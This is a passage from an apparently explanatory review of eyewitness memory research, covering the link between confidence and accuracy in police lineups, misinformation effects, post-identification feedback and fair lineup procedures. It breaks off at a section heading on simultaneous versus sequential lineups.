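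Much of the data suggests that confident identifications remain accurate even in difficult conditions. In experiments that Wixted and Wells review, witnesses who had seen a weapon, had seen a culprit of another race, or had waited up to nine months did worse overall than witnesses in easier conditions, but their confident identifications were about as accurate. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, reanalysed an experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells in which 6,230 people saw a culprit at a simulated distance of between 10 and 210 feet. At 10 feet, 33% of participants confidently identified a suspect, but at 210 feet fewer than 3% did, which suggests that most people at that distance knew they had seen too little. Confident identifications were very accurate at the shorter distances and still 89% accurate at 210 feet.

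The adjustment has limits, though nobody has established where they are. Lockamyeir and colleagues made the task so hard at 20 metres that witnesses could barely tell culprits from innocent people. Only 19 of the 1,194 participants in that condition confidently identified a suspect, and about 63% of them were right. Wixted and Mickes suspect that a few careless participants distorted this small sample. This is possible, but it would take about 84 careless participants to produce all of the roughly seven errors. If 36 participants (3%) had clicked on a random face and claimed to be sure, about six would have picked a suspect, and three of those suspects would have been innocent.

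Newer evidence also counts against a dependable adjustment. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* reports an experiment in which children and adults watched more realistic scenes for longer or shorter times, and high confidence did not predict accuracy. Wixted and Mickes object that participants in studies of poor viewing usually can't opt out, whereas a real witness who saw almost nothing may tell the police so and never view a lineup. That would reduce the problem in practice, but not for witnesses who wrongly think they had a good view.

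Confidence is a weaker guide to accuracy when a witness rejects the lineup than when the witness picks someone, and in Brewer and Wells's experiment the difference was large. One explanation comes from signal detection theory. When a witness picks someone, that face's match to memory can be anywhere from just above the threshold for choosing to far above it. When a witness rejects the lineup, even the best match among the six faces is below the threshold, but seldom far below.

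Wixted and Mickes illustrate their model with an example in which the average culprit's match is two standard deviations above the average innocent person's, and the threshold for an identification is one standard deviation above the innocent average. If half of the lineups contain the culprit, a suspect who only just passes the threshold is as likely to be innocent as guilty, while one whose match is two standard deviations higher is guilty 98% of the time. Accuracy varies less among rejections. If the best face falls just short of the threshold, the culprit is absent 76% of the time, and if it falls half a standard deviation short, 88%. In most rejections the best face is within that half standard deviation, so even a witness who judges the match perfectly has little difference in accuracy to express.

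This is probably only part of the explanation, since some people reject a lineup because nobody in it looks right and others because they hardly remember the culprit. Rejections are still worth recording because they are evidence of the suspect's innocence, and in the data that Wixted and Wells analysed, confident rejections were stronger evidence than hesitant ones. But a rejection is generally weaker evidence of innocence than an identification is of guilt.

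### Evidence from real police lineups

Participants in an experiment know that nobody will go to prison because of what they say. Real witnesses' choices do have consequences, but researchers studying real cases don't know which suspects are guilty. They can partly solve this problem by counting how often witnesses choose fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent. In a fair six-person lineup, witnesses who guess will choose fillers five times as often as the suspect, so researchers can use the number of filler choices to estimate how many innocent suspects witnesses have picked.

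*Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups* (Wixted, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to 348 photo lineups from robbery investigations in Houston in 2013. The suspects were strangers to the witnesses, and the officer who showed the photos did not know which one was of the suspect. Witnesses who chose someone rated their confidence as high, medium or low.

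| Confidence | Chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Estimated suspect-identification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 97% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 87% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 64% |

Witnesses with high confidence chose fillers 17 times, so we can estimate that they chose innocent suspects about three times (17 divided by 5). That leaves about 68 guilty suspects out of the 71 chosen, or 96%. The percentages in the table come from a fuller calculation, which also allows for witnesses who fail to recognise the culprit and guess, and which assumes that half of the lineups contained the culprit. If the true share was nearer the researchers' estimate of 35%, accuracy would be lower at every confidence level, with the largest drop at low confidence.

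Other evidence from the investigations supports the same conclusion. Officers reported independent evidence of guilt for 97 of the 114 suspects whom witnesses identified (85%), and in 67 of the 130 cases in which witnesses rejected the lineup (52%). The share with such evidence also rose with the witness's confidence, though this trend could be due to chance. The investigating officers made these judgements themselves, but a research team that reviewed them got almost the same result.

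The estimate's weak point is its assumption that innocent suspects did not stand out. Wixted and colleagues gave the culprit's description to 49 people who had not seen the crime and asked them to find the suspect in 30 of the lineups. They succeeded 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance. But Fitzgerald and other critics point out that a suspect can stand out to the actual witness for reasons a description doesn't capture. The witness may have seen him on social media, or the police may have suspected him because he resembled a published photograph. If innocent suspects attracted three times as many choices as the average filler, the 17 filler choices would imply that witnesses also picked about ten innocent suspects, and estimated accuracy at high confidence would drop from 96% to about 86%.

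Wixted and Mickes tested the objection by allowing for such a bias in their model, and found no sign of one in the Houston data. They also tested the model on the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, without telling it which lineups contained the culprit. It estimated that 45% of one set of lineups and 60% of another did, and the true figures were 50% and 61%. These results are good support for the method and make a large bias in Houston unlikely. But 348 lineups are too few to exclude a small bias, and other police departments may choose their suspects and fillers less carefully.

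The two sides have also drawn opposite conclusions about poor viewing conditions from the Houston data. Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi found that confident witnesses chose the suspect 87% of the time after a good view but 71% after a poor one, and concluded that poor conditions make even confident witnesses less accurate. Wixted and Mickes reply that this percentage counts filler choices, so it doesn't measure suspect-identification accuracy, which is the share of identified suspects who are guilty. In the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, where the culprit is known, a similar drop from 88% to 73% accompanied a fall in suspect-identification accuracy from 98% to only 96%. Wixted and Mickes are right about what a court needs to know, although witnesses with a poor view were more likely to pick the wrong person.

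How quickly a witness decides can also help. Klobuchar, Steblay and Caligiuri studied lineups in Hennepin County, Minnesota, and recorded "jump-out" identifications, in which the witness chose quickly and with complete certainty. Witnesses made 26 of these in lineups where the suspect was a stranger, and they picked the suspect in 25. If they had been guessing, they would have picked the suspect in only about four. Witnesses who chose more slowly or with less certainty picked the suspect about 60% of the time. The study can't separate the effect of speed from that of certainty, because a jump-out identification required both. Also, nobody formally tested whether the lineups were fair.

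A strong match probably takes less time to recognise, while a weak one leads the witness to compare faces and look for reasons to choose. Wixted and Mickes list decision time and the witness's choice of words among the signs that can add to what confidence shows. A recorded time also has the advantage of staying the same even if the witness later remembers having been sure, as Thompson did.

### First identifications in wrongful convictions

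If confident first identifications are usually right, they should be rare in cases where the witness picked an innocent person. In a 2025 analysis described by BBC Science Focus, Wixted and his team examined more than 900 exonerations in which a witness had misidentified the defendant in court. They found reports of the witness's first identification test in 208 of them. In 18 of these 208 cases, or 9%, the witness had confidently picked the innocent person in that test. The other 190 witnesses had said that the suspect was not in the lineup, picked a filler, or identified the suspect only hesitantly.

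In most of these cases, then, the police had a sign at the first test that the identification might be wrong. In the other 18, the witness was confident and wrong from the beginning, so a court that accepted every confident first identification would still convict some innocent people.

But the 9% is not the error rate of confident witnesses, because a collection of wrongful convictions leaves out the witnesses who were right. The exonerations are therefore compatible with very different levels of accuracy. If the same police departments had also obtained 582 confident first identifications of guilty people, there would be 18 errors out of 600, and confident witnesses would have been right 97% of the time. If there had been only 42 correct identifications, the figure would be 70%.

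The sample may also make confident errors look rarer than they are. Reports of the first test were found in fewer than a quarter of the cases. A prisoner's lawyers have a reason to search for a hesitant first identification because it helps their case, while a confident one does not help them and may help keep an innocent person in prison. Wixted has counted only five exonerations in which a weak or negative first identification helped to overturn the conviction, so the effect of these searches may be slight. It is much harder to know how many innocent prisoners remain undiscovered because the witness was confident from the start.

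Garrett's older collection of 161 DNA exonerations, all with a confident misidentification at trial, shows why the missing records matter. BBC Science Focus reports that information about the first identification was available in 92 of these cases, and that none of those witnesses had said they were confident. The Association for Psychological Science's *Test a Witness’s Memory of a Suspect Only Once* describes what seems to be the same group differently, as the 57% of cases with early doubts or failed identifications. It reports that the witness recalled low confidence in 34 cases, picking someone else or nobody in 64, and not having seen the culprit's face in 15, with some cases counted more than once. If Garrett selected the 92 because the witness recalled such a problem, it is no surprise that none began with a confident identification, and the other 69 witnesses may or may not have been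 sure at first.

### What the critics accept and what they dispute

Few critics still hold that confidence is worthless. Berkowitz, Garrett, Fenn and Loftus accept that a first statement of confidence can be informative in some circumstances. They object to relying on it too much and to making claims that are more certain than the evidence allows. Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2022) replied in *Memory*. Wixted and Mickes cite both papers when they reject the idea that "confidence trumps all". They write that investigators and courts should judge each case on its own facts and consider decision time and the witness's wording as well as confidence.

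The critics have some reason to worry about how Wixted presents the finding. In UC San Diego's *How Eyewitness Memory Can Serve Justice*, he says of confidence on the first test, "It tells you everything." His own figures don't support a claim that strong. Even at 97% accuracy, about one in 33 confident suspect identifications is wrong, and that accuracy figure assumes a fair lineup and a base rate of 50%. Loftus told BBC Science Focus that Wixted overstates the accuracy of memory.

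The people involved still agree on a good deal. Loftus and Garrett joined Wixted and Wells in urging the police to test a witness's memory of a suspect only once, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done*. *Eyewitness suspect identification*, by Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues, brings together researchers who had earlier argued against each other, including Fitzgerald and Wade. They agree that the old view, that confident witnesses were only slightly more accurate than others, should be replaced by a more nuanced one.

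Researchers disagree most about what to do when conditions were poor or unknown. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund argued in response to Wixted and Wells that confidence can still indicate accuracy in such cases. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* reports their view that jurors may learn more from how sure the witness was than from whether the police followed every recommendation. Some evidence supports them. When the police show a witness the suspect alone, confident witnesses are still more accurate than unsure ones, although Wixted and Mickes put the confident witnesses' accuracy at only about 80%. Confidence can therefore help separate more reliable identifications from less reliable ones, even when a confident identification is not reliable enough to convict someone.

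Wixted and Wells argue that a hesitant first identification has a high risk of error however the police ran the lineup, because poor procedure makes hesitant identifications even less accurate. A confident first identification is trustworthy only if the procedure was good. A listener who knows nothing about the procedure can therefore take a witness's early doubt at face value, but needs to find out how the lineup was run before relying on early confidence.

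It is also unclear how the police should record confidence. Seale-Carlisle told BBC Science Focus that "80% sure" may be as certain as one person ever gets, while another person may use the same words to express serious doubt. The Houston police used three categories and the Hennepin County police wrote down the witness's own words, but Wixted and Wells knew of no field study that had compared such methods. Many American police departments still don't record a witness's confidence at all, although the US National Academies recommended in 2014 that they do so. The United Kingdom has no such recommendation.

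## How does information received after an event change a report?

After an event, witnesses can pick up wrong details from questions, conversations and news reports, and now also from chatbots and AI-edited images. Psychologists call the resulting loss of accuracy the misinformation effect. They usually study it by showing participants an event, giving them partly wrong information about it, and then testing their memory. For comparison, they also test memory without wrong information, either in other participants or in the same participants on other details.

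### Two early experiments

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Only the verb in the question differed between groups. Students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, and those who read "contacted" estimated 31.8. Estimates for "collided", "bumped" and "hit" fell in between. The real speed made less difference than the verb. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the average estimate was 37.7 miles per hour for the crash at 20 and 36.1 for one of the crashes at 40.

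These estimates don't show that anyone's memory changed, because a student who hesitates between 30 and 40 may pick the number that suits the verb. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment, with 150 students and a film of a multiple-car accident. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and did not ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, all the students answered the question "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed. Higher speed estimates do not fully explain the difference, because among students who had estimated 6 to 10 miles per hour, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group.

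Nobody had mentioned glass to the 16 students in the "smashed" group who reported seeing it, so they were not repeating a suggestion. Loftus and Palmer think the verb became part of their memory and made them remember a worse accident, and that they then added the glass because bad accidents usually involve some. This seems right for some of them, but the other 34 students in the group correctly said there was no glass. The students had to answer yes or no, so some of the 16 may have been guessing.

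The second classic experiment used a plainly false detail. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun stops at a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half of the students saw a stop sign at the junction and the rest saw a yield sign. A questionnaire then asked some students whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign", and asked the others the same question with a yield sign. Because the question was about the other car and took the sign for granted, students could easily accept the sign without thinking about it. After 20 minutes of unrelated work, they looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before. When the question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% when it had named the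 wrong one. Guessing would have given 50%.

The gap of 34 percentage points overstates the harm, because the students in the better group had been reminded of the right answer. A follow-up split 90 students into three equal groups, one of which got a question that mentioned no sign. In that group 63% answered correctly, compared with 70% of those whose question mentioned the correct sign and 43% of those whose question mentioned the wrong one. Mentioning the wrong sign rather than none lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but this estimate is rough because each group had only 30 students.

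### How large the effect is

Researchers have since repeated the three-phase experiment hundreds of times. The meta-analysis *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies from 1975 to 2025, with 59,079 participants and 1,998 measurements of the effect. On average, misinformation lowered accuracy by 0.735 standard deviations (the effect size *g*). If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant who received misinformation was less accurate than about 77% of those who did not.

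The estimate of the average misinformation effect is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.663 to 0.808, but individual effects vary widely. Their standard deviation is about 0.83, which is larger than the average. If the effects follow a bell curve, nearly one in five would be zero or negative, meaning that the misinformation made no difference or that the people who received it did better. The meta-analysis suggests treating the misinformation effect as a group of related phenomena. The average is therefore of little use to someone judging a single report unless they know something about what the witness heard and when.

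The average may also be less precise than it looks. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, with 432 studies, put the effect at 0.659, with an interval from 0.196 to 1.122. The later version added only 48 studies, too few to explain why its interval is so much narrower, so much of the difference probably comes from changes in the statistical model. Both versions find a clear average effect.

The misinformation effect was larger in experiments where the comparison group remembered the details well. The effect is the difference in accuracy between that group and the misled group. If hardly anyone noticed a detail such as a sign in the first place, the comparison group is guessing too, so misinformation can't lower accuracy as much.

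### What happens to the original memory

Suppose a witness saw a stop sign, read about a yield sign in a questionnaire and now reports a yield sign. The questionnaire may have altered the memory and erased the stop sign. Or both signs may still be in memory, but the witness mistakes the one in the questionnaire for the one at the junction. The witness may also have gone along with the questionnaire because they doubted their own memory or wanted to give the expected answer.

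The witness may also never have noticed the sign, so that the questionnaire filled a gap. Loftus, Miller and Burns checked this by asking 90 other students to fill in a diagram of the scene shortly after they saw the slides. Only 45% drew or named the right sign. The share was higher when the diagram included a car near the junction to direct their attention there, so some of the students who left the sign out had probably seen it but not thought it worth drawing.

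In 1985 McCloskey and Zaragoza pointed out that the usual test, a choice between the original detail and the false one, can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose that 40 of 100 witnesses who receive no misinformation remember the stop sign. The other 60 guess and half of them are right, which makes 70 correct answers. In a similar group of 100 who have read about a yield sign, 40 also remember the stop sign and choose it. Of the other 60, 30 remember reading "yield sign" and choose that, and 30 guess, with 15 right. This group gives 55 correct answers, so its accuracy is 15 percentage points lower even though the misinformation didn't change anyone's memory of the stop sign.

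McCloskey and Zaragoza left the false detail out of the test. Witnesses choose between the stop sign and a sign they have neither seen nor read about, such as "no entry". In the example, the 30 who remember reading "yield sign" now have to guess, and both groups get 70 right. If the misinformation had erased the stop sign from some memories, the misled group would still do worse. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no such difference and concluded that misinformation does not impair the original memory. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) reports that a later meta-analysis by Payne, Toglia and Anastasi did find a small but reliable difference. So some original memories seem to be lost or harder to reach, but this explains only part of the usual effect.

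A test for source confusion asks participants whether each detail came from the event, the later account or both. Asking this usually makes the misinformation effect smaller, as Smołka and Rubínová (2026) note in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*. This suggests that people can often tell the sources apart but don't check unless someone asks. However, many participants in such tests still sincerely say they saw a detail that they had only read about, because they have confused the sources.

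Trust in the source also matters. In an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw, wrong information had almost no effect when it came from the lawyer of a driver in the accident. But trust can't explain everything. Loftus, Miller and Burns told the 90 students in their follow-up the purpose of the experiment and asked which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 who had read about the wrong sign and then picked the wrong slide, only two now answered both questions correctly. The other 15 could have said so at this point if they had picked the wrong slide just to please the experimenters, although some may not have wanted to contradict an answer they had just given.

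Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, repeated the stop-sign study online in *The misinformation effect* (2026). They showed participants a car accident filmed in the game *Grand Theft Auto* and gave some of them the wrong sign in statements attributed to other witnesses. Those participants were again less accurate. In a second experiment, participants chose from four answers and bet points on their choice, so anyone who went along with the misinformation against their own memory risked losing points. The effect became smaller but did not disappear. This is good evidence that misinformation changes both what people remember and what they choose to say.

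In their third experiment, Wiechert and colleagues presented the misleading version before the original event, and the effect disappeared. This counts against the idea that people report the false detail because it is more active in memory. It fits better with later information replacing earlier information or blocking access to it. The researchers are cautious about this conclusion because changing the order could itself have affected the result.

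The explanations have different consequences for someone who has to judge a report:

| What happened | Choice between the original detail and a new one | After a warning about the misinformation | What a questioner can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original memory is gone | Worse than without misinformation | The witness can reject the false detail but can't recall the true one | Look for a statement made before the misinformation |
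| The witness confused the sources | As good as without misinformation | Accuracy can improve | Ask where each detail comes from |
| The witness trusted the later information | As good as without misinformation | Accuracy can improve | Ask only for what the witness saw |
| The witness never noticed the detail | A guess with or without misinformation | "I don't know" becomes more likely | Accept "I don't know" |

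If a witness trusted what someone else said, their report partly repeats that person's evidence, and a listener who treats it as independent confirmation counts the same information twice. If the witness instead mistook what they were told for something they saw, the listener still counts it twice, but the witness can't warn them because they don't realize the detail came from someone else.

### Delay, repetition and other witnesses

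Misinformation tends to make reports less accurate when it arrives late. In the largest experiment by Loftus, Miller and Burns, 648 students took the test at various times up to a week after the slides. At delays of 20 minutes or more, 46% of answers were correct when the misleading question came right after the slides, compared with 31.5% when it came just before the test. Memory of the sign had faded by then, and students who had read nothing about it were guessing after two days. But the late question was also fresher in memory at the test, and the experiment can't fully separate the two causes.

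Late misinformation also reversed the usual relation between confidence and accuracy. Students in the other groups were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those who got the misleading question late were more confident in their wrong answers. Confidence is the best sign of accuracy that a listener has, and misinformation can make it unreliable.

Repeating a false detail strengthens the effect. Mitchell and Zaragoza showed people a film of a burglary and a police chase, then asked questions that introduced a false detail either once or three times. According to a 2025 history of the effect by Loftus and colleagues, people accepted the detail more often after three exposures, and more often still if they had met it in different forms. Later experiments and a meta-analysis, however, found that hearing something from several sources adds nothing beyond the repetition.

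Other witnesses are a common source of wrong details. In one type of experiment, two people watch slightly different versions of an event. They believe they saw the same one, so when they talk about it, each can mislead the other in good faith. *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation* describes a version in which experimenters told participants that they had seen a set of pictures for half as long, or twice as long, as their partner, although everyone had seen them for the same time. Those who believed they had seen the pictures for less time adopted more of their partner's mistakes. Their memories were presumably no worse, so the difference came from how much they trusted their own memories. A witness who says "she had a better view than I did" may therefore have adopted some of the other woman's account.

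Discussion can also change whom a witness blames. Battista, Lanciano and colleagues (2026), in *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, cite experiments in which people who read another witness's statement came to accuse the same innocent person. In their own experiment, 184 students watched a two-minute video in which a professor briefly touches a student's hand or shoulder while helping them. A day later, some read that the professor was under investigation for sexual harassment, and the others read something neutral. Those who read about the investigation made more memory errors, judged the touch more inappropriate and recommended harsher punishment. The change in judgement was clearest when the professor was a man and the student a woman.

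The information about the investigation did not contradict anything in the video. Viewers could reasonably let it affect their opinion of the professor, but anyone who asks them how the touch looked at the time now gets an answer that also reflects the investigation.

Young children and older adults accept misinformation more often than young adults do. People who were drunk when they saw a staged theft were more open to suggestion a week later, when they were sober. Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024), in *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect*, link stronger cognitive abilities, such as working memory, with lower susceptibility, but no known ability makes a person immune. Training doesn't guarantee protection either. Loftus and colleagues describe a study in which military personnel went through a stressful 30-minute interrogation as part of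 an exercise, and misinformation later changed what they reported about it, including who the interrogator was. A listener can probably learn more from what a witness has heard since the event than from what kind of person the witness is.

### What warnings can repair

If much of the effect comes from source confusion and trust, a warning given after the misinformation but before the test should help. Blank and Launay combined 25 papers on such warnings. In the experiments that allowed a full comparison, people who had received misinformation about a detail were right about it 51.5% of the time without a warning and 63.3% with one. Accuracy on details about which they had received no misinformation fell from 74.7% to 71.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The gap in accuracy shrank from about 23 percentage points to 8.

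The recovery shows that many of the original details were still in memory, or that people could at least work out the right answer once they distrusted the wrong one. On a test with only two options, a witness can find the true detail by rejecting the false one, so improvement on such a test is weak evidence that the witness remembers the original. But Blank and Launay found a similar improvement in recall tests, where the witness has to come up with the original detail.

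The most effective warnings explained why the experimenters had included wrong information and how the experiment worked. No significant misinformation effect remained after these warnings, but only three of the papers used them. They are also hard to replicate outside a laboratory, because a detective rarely knows what a witness has heard or which parts of it were false. It is more realistic to warn a witness only that other accounts may contain mistakes. Such general warnings were not significantly less effective than more specific ones, though this comparison rests on few studies.

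Newer experiments have found that warnings don't always help. Smołka and Rubínová showed 309 people four videos of surveillance missions that followed the same pattern, then gave them an account of the first mission, supposedly from a fellow witness. A general warning reduced errors when participants had to recognise the right details, but not when they had to recall them. False details from one of the other three missions were harder to resist than entirely new ones. Someone describing one of many similar work meetings or arguments at home has the same difficulty, and a general reminder to be careful may not help them much.

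Warnings can also make people reject true details. Echterhoff and colleagues found that, after a warning, participants dropped some correct details because the discredited account had mentioned them too. They called this the "tainted truth" effect. It is a reason to ask where particular details came from as well as giving a general warning.

The timing of a warning also affects whether it reduces memory errors, according to *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors* (Wulff, Karanian and colleagues, 2025). Participants watched a 22-minute burglary scene from the film *Rififi*. A day later, some of them took a memory test, and then everyone heard an account of the burglary with some details wrong. On a final test soon afterwards, people who had taken the earlier test were right about 30% of the details that the account had changed, compared with 40% for the others.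 A warning before the final test raised accuracy on these details from 23% to 36% among those who had taken the earlier test. In a second experiment, the warning and the final test came a day after the false account, and the warning no longer helped.

An earlier test can make people more open to misinformation, even though recalling something usually strengthens the memory. One explanation is that people learn from the test questions which details matter, so they pay more attention when the later account mentions them. The results fit this explanation, since people who had taken the earlier test learned more from the account whether it was true or false. When it was correct, they got 73% of those details right on the final test, compared with 53% for those who had not. Another explanation is that recalling a memory makes it temporarily easier to change.

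Several earlier experiments found that taking a test after an event made people more suggestible, but in the meta-analysis of 480 studies, such a test made no significant difference on average to the size of the misinformation effect. That average covers many procedures, so an earlier test may still increase suggestibility under some conditions, such as those Wulff and colleagues used. But the evidence no longer supports a general worry that an early interview makes witnesses easier to mislead. An early account also preserves what the witness said before hearing other versions, so a later listener can compare it with what the witness says afterward.

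### Memories of whole events

Information received later can lead people to report remembering a whole event that never happened, which is a much larger change than misremembering a road sign. In a study from the 1990s, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell told people an invented story about getting lost in a shopping mall as children, as if a relative had supplied it. They counted 25% as remembering it fully or partly. In a 2023 paper, other researchers who repeated the study with 123 participants counted 35%. Mock jurors who judged the participants' accounts were very likely to believe that the event had happened.

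Andrews and Brewin objected in 2024 that the coding in the newer study was too generous. Many participants in the 35% had recalled few of the suggested details, and some may have been remembering a real occasion when they got lost, as many children do. Defenders of the research published replies in 2025. Recalling few details isn't enough to dismiss these cases, because a false memory doesn't have to contain every suggested detail, just as a true memory doesn't contain everything that happened. The objection about real occasions is harder to answer, because relatives don't know about every time a child was lost. A participant who moved a real memory to the wrong place would have made a source-monitoring error.

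Whichever rate is right, it comes from studies in which researchers deliberately suggested an event, often with a relative's apparent support and in more than one interview. A listener therefore has reason to ask whether someone first suggested the event to the person and kept encouraging them to remember it.

### Remarks after an identification

Some information changes how sure witnesses are even though it contains nothing about the event. In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a security video of a man and told them he had gone on to shoot a guard. The participants then chose from a set of photographs that did not include him, so every choice was wrong. Some then heard a remark such as "Good, you identified the actual suspect", and others heard nothing. Those who heard the remark later said they had been more certain when they chose. They also reported having had a better view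 of the man and paying more attention to him, although everyone had watched the same video.

Later experiments confirmed this post-identification feedback effect. *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* uses feedback as a reliable way to shift confidence after both correct and false identifications. A confirming remark raises mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation, so the average mistaken witness who hears one is surer than about 84% of those who don't. Correct witnesses gain less confidence, partly because many are already fairly sure.

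The overall rise in confidence matters less than how much more it rises for mistaken witnesses than for correct ones. Suppose that on a confidence scale from 0 to 100, mistaken witnesses average 50 and correct ones 75. If a confirming remark adds 20 points for the mistaken witnesses and 10 for the correct ones, the averages become 70 and 85, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15. Both groups now sound confident, so a listener has more trouble telling them apart. The high accuracy of confident first identifications is therefore little reason to trust confidence that a witness expresses after such a remark, as Jennifer Thompson did at Ronald Cotton's trial.

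Courts have often judged identifications by asking how good a view the witness had and how closely they were watching. Feedback distorts these answers too, so a witness's reports of high confidence, a good view and close attention may all depend on one remark by a police officer. This is probably because people don't keep a separate record of how sure they felt. When asked later, they work it out from what they now believe, and a person who has just been told they were right finds it natural to think they saw the man well.

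Witnesses can't reliably tell whether the remark influenced them. In Wells and Bradfield's experiment, the confidence of those who said it had not affected them had risen as much as that of those who said it had. They were probably being honest, because they had no memory of their lower confidence to compare with. Only a record of their confidence made before the remark can show the change.

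## Which lineup procedures make an identification more trustworthy?

Police remarks are one of several things that can spoil an identification, and psychologists have worked out precautions against most of them. Many of these precautions come from Wells and Luus's 1990 analogy between a lineup and an experiment. As Wixted and Wells explain it, the police have a hypothesis, such as that the man in position four is the robber. The officer who runs the lineup is the experimenter, the witness is the participant, and the witness's choice is the result. An experiment tests a hypothesis only if the hypothesis can fail. Fillers make this possible, because a witness who picks one is clearly wrong.

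An identification is more trustworthy when the lineup has only one suspect, the suspect does not stand out, the witness is told that the culprit may be absent, the administrator does not know who the suspect is, and the witness states their confidence immediately. These five "pristine" conditions go back to a 1998 paper for the American Psychology-Law Society.

### One suspect who does not stand out

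Wixted and Wells compare a lineup of only suspects, like the photographs Thompson saw first, to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer. In the Houston field study, 104 of the 218 witnesses who picked someone picked a filler. If every photograph had shown a suspect, all 104 mistakes would have looked like evidence against a suspect.

Fillers protect an innocent suspect only if they are plausible choices. Suppose a witness described a tall, thin man with a moustache, and only the suspect has a moustache. A witness who remembers the face poorly will probably still pick him. Researchers check for this with the mock-witness test, which Wells and two colleagues developed in 1979. They give the witness's description to people who never saw the crime and ask them to find the suspect. In a fair six-person lineup, about one in six should succeed. If 30 out of 60 succeed, the lineup protects the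 suspect no better than a fair lineup of two people would.

The main set of Houston lineups passed this test. Wixted and Mickes mention another set that turned out to be somewhat biased, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis. The finding that confident witnesses in Houston were highly accurate therefore applies to the fairer lineups.

A lineup can pass the mock-witness test and still be unfair. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault he did not commit. The police had found him through a sketch made with the victim's help, and he closely resembled the real attacker. Anyone the police find this way will look like the sketch, and so probably like the culprit, even if he is innocent. If the fillers match only the verbal description, he will stand out to a witness who saw the culprit's face. Wixted and Wells therefore recommend choosing fillers who also resemble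 the sketch, or the security camera image if that is how the police found the suspect.

An unfair lineup also makes confidence less informative. *Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups* (Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Key and colleagues in which witnesses who saw biased lineups were quick and confident whether they were right or wrong. In another experiment, adding fillers who looked nothing like the culprit made witnesses more confident when they chose an innocent lookalike.

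However, the fillers should not look too much like the suspect, because even a witness with a good memory would then struggle to pick out the culprit. Colloff and colleagues found that witnesses did better when the fillers all fitted the description but otherwise looked unlike the suspect.

### What the administrator says and knows

Witnesses often assume that the police have caught the culprit and that they need to pick him out. If they are warned that he may not be in the lineup, they know that "none of these" can be the right answer. According to Wixted and Wells, it was the right answer in every case of mistaken identification that DNA testing has overturned.

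Quinlivan and colleagues (2012) found that the warning largely lost its effect when they first led witnesses to believe that the culprit would be in the lineup. When the culprit was absent, these witnesses made more mistaken identifications and were more confident in them. A detective who phones a witness and says "We got the guy" could have the same effect, and the record of the lineup would still show a correct warning. Wixted and Wells know of no workable way to prevent this.

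An administrator who knows which person is the suspect can influence the witness without meaning to. Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001), in *Lineup Administrators' Expectations*, tested this with 52 pairs of psychology students. One student in each pair watched a video of a staged theft, and the other then followed a script to show them a photo lineup. The experimenters led some administrators to believe that the thief was in position three, five or six, and told the others nothing. The thief was not in the lineup. Witnesses who picked the person the administrator expected were much more confident than they would otherwise have been.

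Video recordings showed that the administrators' expectations had affected how they behaved after the witness's choice. Yet all of them believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none. There were only about 13 pairs in each condition, so the experiment can't measure the size of the effect precisely. But it is good evidence that telling officers not to react is not enough to prevent feedback, and that asking the people involved is not a reliable way to find out whether anyone influenced the witness.

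In a double-blind lineup, the administrator doesn't know who the suspect is, so their reactions can't point to him. If every available officer in a small department knows who the suspect is, the detective can put each photograph in a folder, shuffle the folders, and let the witness open them where the detective can't see the photographs. A laptop can also show the photographs in random order with its screen turned away from the detective.

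*Memory strength and lineup presentation moderate effects of administrator influence*, an experiment with 313 pairs, found that the influence of an administrator who knew who the suspect was depended on how strong the witness's memory was and how the administrator showed the faces. *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021) reports that administrators can affect witnesses' choices and confidence even in lineups that are supposed to be double-blind.

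Clark and colleagues found that an administrator who knows which person is the suspect can sometimes make identifications more accurate, because witnesses are easier to steer towards a guilty suspect than an innocent one. This is a poor reason to let the administrator know, because the identification then partly repeats what the police already believed and is not independent evidence.

The fifth condition is that witnesses state their confidence immediately after making an identification, before feedback or preparation for cross-examination can inflate it. The blind administrator should record this statement, because an officer who knows the witness picked the suspect may show approval before asking how confident the witness is.

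### Faces together or one at a time

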